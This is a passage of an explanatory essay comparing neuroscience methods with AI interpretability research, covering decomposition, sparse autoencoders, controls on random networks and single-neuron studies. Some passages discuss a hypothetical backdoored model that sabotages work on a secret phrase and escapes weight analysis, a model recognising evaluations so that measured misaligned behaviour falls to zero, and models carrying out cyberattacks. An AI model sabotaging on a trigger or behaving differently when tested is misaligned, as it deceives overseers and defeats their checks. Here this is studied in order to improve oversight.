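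The method used about 10,000 pieces and needed an average of 205 of them for each word or word fragment. Many had a recognisable function. Some responded to words such as "and" and "or", and others helped close brackets. When the researchers allowed more pieces in further runs, the number in use stayed about the same, which is some evidence that the pieces reflect the model's real structure. Two pieces that direct attention to recent words were spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have missed part of the mechanism.

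The decomposition is still a rough description of the model. With all its pieces, it performed as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces the method marked as necessary, it performed as well as the original had after 8% to 12%. When the researchers searched harder, they found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. They mainly traced how strongly the pieces influence one another, which they acknowledge does not yet explain what the model computes.

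To test whether they could control the model's behavior, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They had also chosen the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone are not enough to determine which pieces are real, for the reason the copying example illustrates. Their method finds pieces of the weights and patterns in the activations together, and ties each piece to one pattern. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. A language model was given five texts, four of which activated a piece, and had to pick the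 one that did not. For Qwen, it picked correctly 57% of the time with pieces from the new method and 22% with pieces from the earlier method, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing selected pieces also affected the intended patterns 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones.

This was a large step up in model size, but the single Qwen matrix holds only about 0.2% of the model's weights. The largest model that Cao and colleagues split in full was GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. There they found pieces of a known mechanism that helps the model choose the right name when a sentence mentions two people. The comparison is also harsher on the earlier method than it looks, because Bushnaq's team designed that method to split a whole model at once.

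The computing power required is another obstacle. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes looking only for the pieces that a model uses on a chosen set of data. This takes less computation, but researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for.

### Training models to be readable

AI researchers can train a model to have simpler wiring, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

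For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers worked out three of them by hand, which took about a day each. One closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The entire circuit has nine connections.

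Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake is much stronger evidence of understanding than explaining the examples used to find the circuit.

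The researchers found these circuits by running the model on examples of each task. They hope people will eventually be able to find circuits just by following the connections. This looks feasible for the quotation mark circuit, because its main parts have only 41 connections in total. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the secondary parts add another 1,217, so they thought this circuit would be difficult to find without examples.

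In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, noted where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of the weight's benefit, and keeping it only where the rule didn't apply preserved no more than 25%. By their strictest measure, rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao's model, but for only 0.4% in an ordinary model with 70 million weights. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

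Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both limits. One way around them is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between their activations. In early tests, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's answer too. Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more access to the models would not provide one.

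### How far access carries

Between January 2025 and September 2026, parameter decomposition progressed from toy models to decomposing all of GPT-2 small and one matrix of an 8-billion-weight model. Connectome research took 38 years to get from the worm's wiring diagram to the fly's. Researchers spent most of that time making the map, a step that AI researchers can skip, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly AI researchers will learn to interpret weights.

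It is fairer to compare interpretability with neuroscience after wiring diagrams became available. Neuroscientists did best with circuits whose function they already knew, such as detecting motion or responding to touch. Interpretability researchers have also done best with tasks they chose themselves, such as closing quotation marks. In both fields, discovering an unknown function from the connections is much harder. Even the most successful methods for reading weights rely on running the model, as the fly model relied on training for a known task, and none of them can interpret a large model from its weights alone.

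This hardly matters for most purposes, because running a model is easy, but it does matter when researchers are looking for behaviour they have not yet seen. Suppose someone has trained a model to sabotage its work whenever its input contains a secret phrase. The instructions are in the weights, and in principle a person could find them there without knowing the phrase. But current decomposition methods divide the weights based on what the model uses on the available text. If the phrase never appears in that text, nothing would lead these methods to separate the sabotage from everything else in the weights, even though researchers have all the weights.

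## Tests of the methods on systems with known answers

Researchers can't look up the right answer when a method produces a finding about a brain or a large language model, but they can test the method on a system whose answer they already know. If the system contains nothing to find, every finding is false. If people built the system or have fully mapped it, researchers can compare the method's result with the correct answer. Neuroscientists have run the first kind of test on a dead fish and the second on a video game chip. AI researchers now run similar tests on untrained networks and networks with planted mechanisms.

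### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon with fMRI, first presented the experiment at a conference in 2009, and described it in a 2010 paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They bought the fish at a market and scanned it an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, asked it what the people were feeling, and compared the signal in each voxel during the photographs with the signal during rest. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity, 81 cubic millimetres in size, and a smaller region in its spinal column were "active" at p < 0.001.

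A threshold of p < 0.001 means that noise alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 tests. That is strict for a single test, but a brain scan involves a test for every voxel, and a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. Even 10,000 independent tests of pure noise would produce 10 false positives on average, and the chance of at least one is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999^10,000). Neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, so the false positives form clumps that look like active regions.

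The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5% across 10,000 tests, each voxel must reach p < 0.000005. This can hide real effects, so Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections designed for data like theirs. Neither left any active voxels in the salmon, even when the researchers raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

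The Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons dates from 1936, and every major software package for brain scans already included some correction. Yet Bennett and colleagues found that only 347 of 490 fMRI papers published in five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 posters had. The salmon study had trouble getting published, as Murphy reported in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), and some researchers objected that corrections were too strict and would miss true effects. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, a humorous science award, in 2012. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

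*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several other problems that took longer to find. A 2016 study showed that widely used statistical procedures were still inflating false positives. In 2020, research groups that analysed the same data to answer the same question got different results. A 2022 study added to the evidence that small samples had produced spurious links between brains and behaviour. Researchers began using fMRI on people in the early 1990s, so the dead salmon study came nearly 20 years later, and the field was still finding basic errors after 30.

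### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Testing a method on a dead fish can expose false positives, but it cannot show whether the method finds what is really there. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches), and written a simulation accurate enough to run video games. In the simulation, researchers can read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and they can remove any transistor.

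Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the adding circuit, and the chip stores the sum and reads the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce this explanation. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

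They began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. A few were necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specialized for Donkey Kong.

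No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, because the transistors belong to simple circuits that any program can use. Suppose one transistor carries the 1 when an addition overflows into the next digit. If Donkey Kong needs that carry while it loads and the other two games do not, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. The lesion result is correct and would replicate perfectly, but it does not show that the transistor carries digits.

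Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, or how its firing depends on some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and compared the spike rates with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They examined five of these and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip's activity and the screen's brightness both change between stages of a game.

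The wiring was a little more informative. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several "types", including one that stores information and others that mostly invert a signal. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it computes. The researchers also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps predict activity in another. The test correctly linked the registers, where the chip stores numbers, to the accumulator, where it collects results. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

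Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals known to be in the chip. Some patterns matched the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. A neuroscientist with the same result could reasonably say that the transistors, as a population, encode these variables, but would still not know that the chip follows instructions.

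*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do which jobs. Noise, missing data or a lack of interventions can't explain it. Someone who knows what a binary adder is can look for one and test the candidate quickly, while removing all 3,510 transistors in turn without that concept produces a long list of effects. The failure is the cleanest evidence that full access and unrestricted intervention are not enough without the right concepts.

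### Objections to the chip study

A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains and AI models learn. Most of the chip's transistors have a narrow digital job, and 44% of all its transistors are indispensable to every game. Learned networks usually spread their work over many units and can survive the loss of one, so a lesion means something different in them. Neurons also have far more inputs than transistors. But the chip should be easier to analyze in other ways, because it is small, has no randomness, and consists of modules that people designed to be understood. Some of the methods tried on the chip have passed tests in brains. Decoders built from the tuning of place cells can predict where a rat is on data they were not fitted to, and nothing comparable happened with the brightness transistors. Jonas and Kording therefore go too far in seeing little reason to think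 their methods would be more meaningful on brains.

Jonas and Kording also used simple textbook techniques, some of which can detect only linear relationships, and applied each one naively, without following up on the results. A real laboratory that found a transistor only Donkey Kong seemed to need would trace its connections and test its role in more programs, and might discover the adder that way. The study therefore shows that running the standard analyses does not produce understanding, but it does not show that a persistent team with the same tools would fail.

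The choice of behaviours is a bigger weakness. The study used only three games, and the chip only started them, because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no working joystick. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They kept to whole games because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use just one function of its brain. AI researchers can come much closer by writing thousands of prompts that differ only in whether a quotation mark is single or double, as Gao's team did to find its nine-connection circuit. The chip study is therefore too pessimistic a guide to narrow skills in AI models. It applies better to questions about everything a model does, for which nobody can list the relevant functions in advance.

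### Random networks as controls

The AI counterpart of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. It has the same architecture and inputs as the trained model but has learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in it must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which probes, causal analyses and other popular methods produced plausible explanations of such networks.

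Probes can succeed on a random network because random weights scramble the input without destroying it. If a film review contains the word "awful", the word leaves a distinctive trace in the activations that a probe can learn to recognise. The paper's remedy is to train the same probe on 100 randomised copies of the model, count how many do at least as well as the original, add 1, and divide by 101 to get a p-value. If none does as well, p ≈ 0.01.

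Some well-known findings look weaker when trained models are compared with randomised copies. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but no layer's results were distinguishable from those of the randomised copies. When probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. Another probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the way Pythia-160m, a small language model, represented their names. The model's initial representations of the words already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random ones, so it had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing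 would suggest.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers commonly score the features by having a language model describe each one and then use the description to identify text that activates it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on real and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). The scores for the real and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped.

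Features from random models mostly responded to single words, such as "small" or "tasks", while the later layers of trained models also had more abstract ones. So the autoencoders had picked up some of what the models learned, but the score did not reflect this. In 2023 Anthropic researchers had tried a similar control on a one-layer model, and the score distinguished the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues found that the gap in scores between trained and random models narrowed as models grew, so passing the control on a small model is weak evidence that a method would pass it on a large one.

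Interventions test whether a model uses the information, which should make them more reliable, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can be completely misleading. Its main language task was to finish sentences like "Ana and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. To test whether a model uses the algorithm, researchers replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from a sentence in which Ana is the giver. If the model now answers "Ben", as the algorithm predicts, the swap counts as a success.

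Researchers first find the variable by training a map that translates the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. When Sutter and colleagues allowed this map to be a complicated non-linear network, it achieved 100% success on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map of this kind exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task.

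This is possible because a random network's activations still contain the names and their order, so a powerful enough map can read them, calculate the right answer itself, and write in activations that produce it. When the maps were restricted to linear operations, success stayed low in untrained models and rose roughly in line with the model's real ability. The complicated maps also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training. Both checks are useful safeguards, but the linear restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so.

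Random controls also cannot rule out competing explanations of the same trained network. Suppose the network has two pathways, A and B, and each can produce the right answer alone. One researcher removes everything except A, sees the right answer, and concludes that the network uses A. Another does the same with B. Both explanations pass this test, and a random network would fail it. The researchers would have to remove A and leave the rest in place to discover that the network does not depend on A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this ambiguity as more serious than false positives, because better statistics alone will not remove it.

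### Planted features and compiled programs

AI researchers can also build an equivalent of the 6502, a system whose mechanism they already know, and then try to recover that mechanism. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. Nobody knows either number for a real model.

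The test measured each autoencoder's explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that it can reproduce, and its recovery, which is the share of the true features that it finds. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. If real models are similar, these methods are most likely to miss things a model rarely does, which may include deceiving people.

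A good reconstruction is weak evidence of the right features because many different sets of parts can add up to the same whole, as with the matrix that copies two numbers. Korznikov and colleagues also compared normally trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, with versions whose directions or activation patterns were largely random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to facts, against 0.72. But the best of these versions could still learn a good deal, because training could move each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start. With the directions frozen completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. The scores therefore carry some information, but they are poor at distinguishing good features from bad ones.

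Planted features are only as realistic as the assumptions used to create them. In Korznikov's data the features occur independently, whereas in language "doctor" and "hospital" tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses known answers to test the scoring methods themselves. Its test set includes three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one made from the true features, so a score that fails to tell them apart is not measuring what it should.

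Other benchmarks build whole mechanisms into networks. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a working network of the kind used in language models, so researchers know what every part does. These weights look unnatural, so a benchmark called InterpBench retrains the networks until their weights resemble those of ordinary models, while keeping the mechanism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these circuits, with 163 labelled components, to grade explanations written by AI agents.

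Failing a test like this is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. A method that can't recover planted features under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better on a real model. But because somebody already understood every planted mechanism, a method that passes may still fail on a mechanism that no programmer would have thought of and that researchers have no concept for.

### How quickly each field found its errors

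AI researchers have found their false positives much faster than neuroimaging researchers did. Researchers began using probes on neural networks in about 2016, and by 2018 others were comparing the results with those from random networks. Large-scale work with sparse autoencoders on language models began in 2023, and Heap's team published its controls in January 2025. Neuroimaging took nearly two decades to produce the dead salmon study. Much of the difference comes from access, because nobody can randomise the synapses of a living brain and scan it again, and scanning a dead fish is a crude substitute for that control. An AI researcher can randomise a model in seconds and often needs only to run it again.

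Researchers in interpretability and neuroimaging have been slower to adopt controls than to invent them, and have often skipped tests that took little effort. A 2018 study showed that a popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave plausible results even for networks with random weights. Seven years later, Heap's team was still recommending random controls as a routine step. In neuroimaging, Bennett's team found that researchers had skipped a correction included in their software in nearly 30% of the 2008 papers it checked.

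We should therefore date a success in interpretability from when the claim passes such tests, not from when somebody announces it. Judging by automated scores, sparse autoencoders were splitting language models into understandable features by 2023, but by early 2026 researchers knew that near-random features could score almost as well. The lag for probes and sparse autoencoders was about two years. If that holds, outsiders will not know until about 2029 whether a method that a company announces in 2027 detects most problems in its models. They may wait longer if the method misses problems that nobody yet has a concept for, because tests with random networks and planted mechanisms would not reveal this.

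## Results from AI models: what interpretability has found since 2020

If AI models resemble brains in the ways that matter, researchers should by now be able to locate, decode and control many things inside them, but still lack a complete account of any large model. Interpretability results since 2020 fit this prediction fairly well, and two of the best-known research groups no longer make complete accounts their main goal. But in autumn 2026 several teams reported that single neurons in language models are much easier to understand than most of the field had thought, which nobody would have expected from the history of neuroscience.

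### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and four co-authors tried to explain parts of the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. One of their clearest examples was a neuron that detects cars, which takes input from earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Anyone can check in the weights that windows near the top of its field of view raise its activation and windows near the bottom lower it, while wheels do the reverse.

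Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to trace. If a later neuron takes input from this one, the connection alone does not show whether it is using information about cats or about cars. Olah and Cammarata also found that the car detector fed into several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They concluded that the network was spreading "car" across the dog neurons to save space.

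Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 and tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. The explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The same year, as Cammarata recounts, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

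### How superposition works

The leading explanation was superposition. A network with two neurons can store two concepts without any interference, but it can store more if it tolerates some. Suppose it represents three concepts as patterns of activation that point in different directions:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by that concept's pattern, element by element, and adds up the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The readings for A and B are then 0.5 each, so the network detects the right concepts at half their strength. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and every reading is zero.

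Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. That is true of most concepts in ordinary text, since a typical sentence mentions very few of the things a language model has learned about. In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more concepts than they had dimensions once the concepts were rare enough.

Neither neuron in the example represents a single concept, and the first responds to all three, much like a neuron with mixed selectivity. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose the network stores only two concepts, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts do not interfere with each other, and a researcher can separate them perfectly by rotating the axes.

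### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that involve many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. From 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the original network's activations from a long list of features.

Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations x into feature strengths f, and its second half, the decoder, turns the strengths back into a copy x̂:

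f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c.

E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list of features is usually much longer than the list of neurons. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term measures how inaccurate the copy is. The second grows as the autoencoder uses more features or uses them more strongly, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly using meaningless features. An autoencoder trained with both terms on the three-concept network does best with one feature each for A, B and C, because it can then copy most activations using a single feature.

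The second term also makes the copy less accurate. If x is (1, 0) and the autoencoder uses only feature A at strength s, the total is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest when s = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best strength is 0.9, so the copy is 10% too weak. Later designs avoid this distortion, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but using fewer features still makes the copy less accurate.

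*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Anthropic's work on a one-layer model that year made sparse autoencoders popular. In 2024 Anthropic applied them to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found millions of features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature that it amplified to create Golden Gate Claude.

The copies were still poor substitutes for the original activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer of a language model usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers had mostly reported the damage as a change in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, which made the damage look smaller. Each reduction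 in loss takes more computing power than the last, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0. To trace a whole circuit, researchers have to insert autoencoders at many layers, which can make the damage worse.

The features also depend on the autoencoder. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features may differ between independently trained autoencoders, while the broader subspaces the features occupy are reproducible. If two equally good autoencoders produce different lists of features, neither list can simply be the model's own set of concepts. The controls with random networks and planted features added further reasons for doubt in 2025 and 2026.

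### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by drawing attribution graphs.

The researchers first trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's MLP layers, with features at one layer feeding into features at later layers. For a given prompt, they then fixed the model's attention at the pattern from its normal run. This made the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate as the first feature's strength times a fixed weight. They removed the weakest effects and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of how the prompt led to the answer. Because the imitation is imperfect, the diagrams also contain error terms for whatever the features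 missed.

For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet. Features for the word "rabbit" were active before it started the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with a different rhyme.

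The Anthropic researchers read an intermediate step in the model's response to the Dallas prompt, swapped in another and predicted the result. Neuroscientists have done nothing comparable for a memory. Liu's team could make a mouse freeze by activating tagged cells, but they could not do this with an intermediate step in the mouse's recall.

However, the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This does not mean they understood a quarter of the model, because they chose the prompts themselves and each graph covers only one prompt. The graphs also do not show why the model's attention went where it did, since the method holds attention fixed. For many tasks, that is a large part of what a researcher would want to explain.

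### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that ambitious work of this kind, including their own, had achieved disappointingly little.

Sparse autoencoders were their main example. The team spent much of 2024 improving them and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. They later thought this measure was a poor guide to whether the features were useful. Practical tests were more informative, and the results were mostly discouraging. The team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making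 models unlearn things. They were better for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model has learned any facts about a person.

Nanda's team now recommends starting with a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, and trying the simplest method first. Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. The result is a direction v that roughly represents "this is a test". During the evaluation they then changed the activations h to

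h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, after years of work by many researchers, did no better than this vector from a single pair of prompts.

The Anthropic researchers had only a very incomplete idea of how the model recognised tests, but the intervention was useful anyway.

Nanda's team also listed obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Autoencoders' reconstruction errors show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes the results of removing a component hard to interpret. Superposition may spread a concept over several layers. Models increasingly work through long tasks by writing out intermediate steps and using outside tools, so the mechanism behind a result no longer lies within a single pass through the network. Models with simpler wiring, like OpenAI's weight-sparse ones, seem unlikely to become cheap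 enough to compete with the best. The team did not rule out success with more time and investment, and they still want some researchers to try. Nanda had sounded more pessimistic in an interview earlier that year, in which the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

Anthropic has since moved the same way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that over the past year the team shifted from trying to fully understand networks to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on people and systems outside the company,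 and explain why the model acted as it did.

Some newer methods are much closer to decoding than to reverse-engineering. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present a technique for reading the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output.

Two leading teams set out to explain AI models completely and, within about six years, settled mainly for decoding and control. Neuroscience's record would have suggested this outcome. But both teams also say they want results in time for the AI systems now being built, which makes the change weaker evidence that complete accounts are impossible. With that deadline, they could sensibly drop a project even if it would have worked in 20 years.

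### Cammarata's case for single neurons

Researchers turned from neurons to autoencoders because they believed that neurons were unreadable. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, published a long essay arguing that it was mistaken.

Cammarata reinterprets the original evidence. *Media Monitor* reports that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape shared by a cat's face and a car's front. The spread of the car detector into the dog neurons is harder to reinterpret, but Cammarata points out that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons in which the car was supposedly hidden. He knows of no other published circuit with the same pattern.

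His experiments with InceptionV1 are stronger evidence than these reinterpretations. Almost no neuron in the original model's last layer was easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements that help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the reason for polysemantic neurons, the smallest networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron than the larger ones. Instead, their neurons represented coarser concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

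He suggests that most of the remaining odd combinations come from how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, although each step followed naturally from the one before.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. The figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone who counts the weak activations could reasonably say it has three jobs. Cammarata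 accepts that a different threshold would give a different percentage, and cares more about whether the things that share a neuron belong together.

### Measurements on language models

Before Cammarata returned to neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits traced through autoencoder features. If researchers need no more neurons than features, they lose one of the main reasons for training autoencoders.

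Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with measurements on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of its layers contains many small "expert" networks, and a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of them. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

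A 2.9% rise in loss is modest, but it corresponds to a large cut in training compute. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, which would make the rise equivalent to cutting a model's training compute to roughly 56% of its original level (1.029⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.56). The conversion is rough because the exponent varies between models, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute meaningfully to the model's performance.

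Next, the researchers looked at which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

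- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test. A vague description such as "the American West" would also distinguish most passages about Colorado from random ones.

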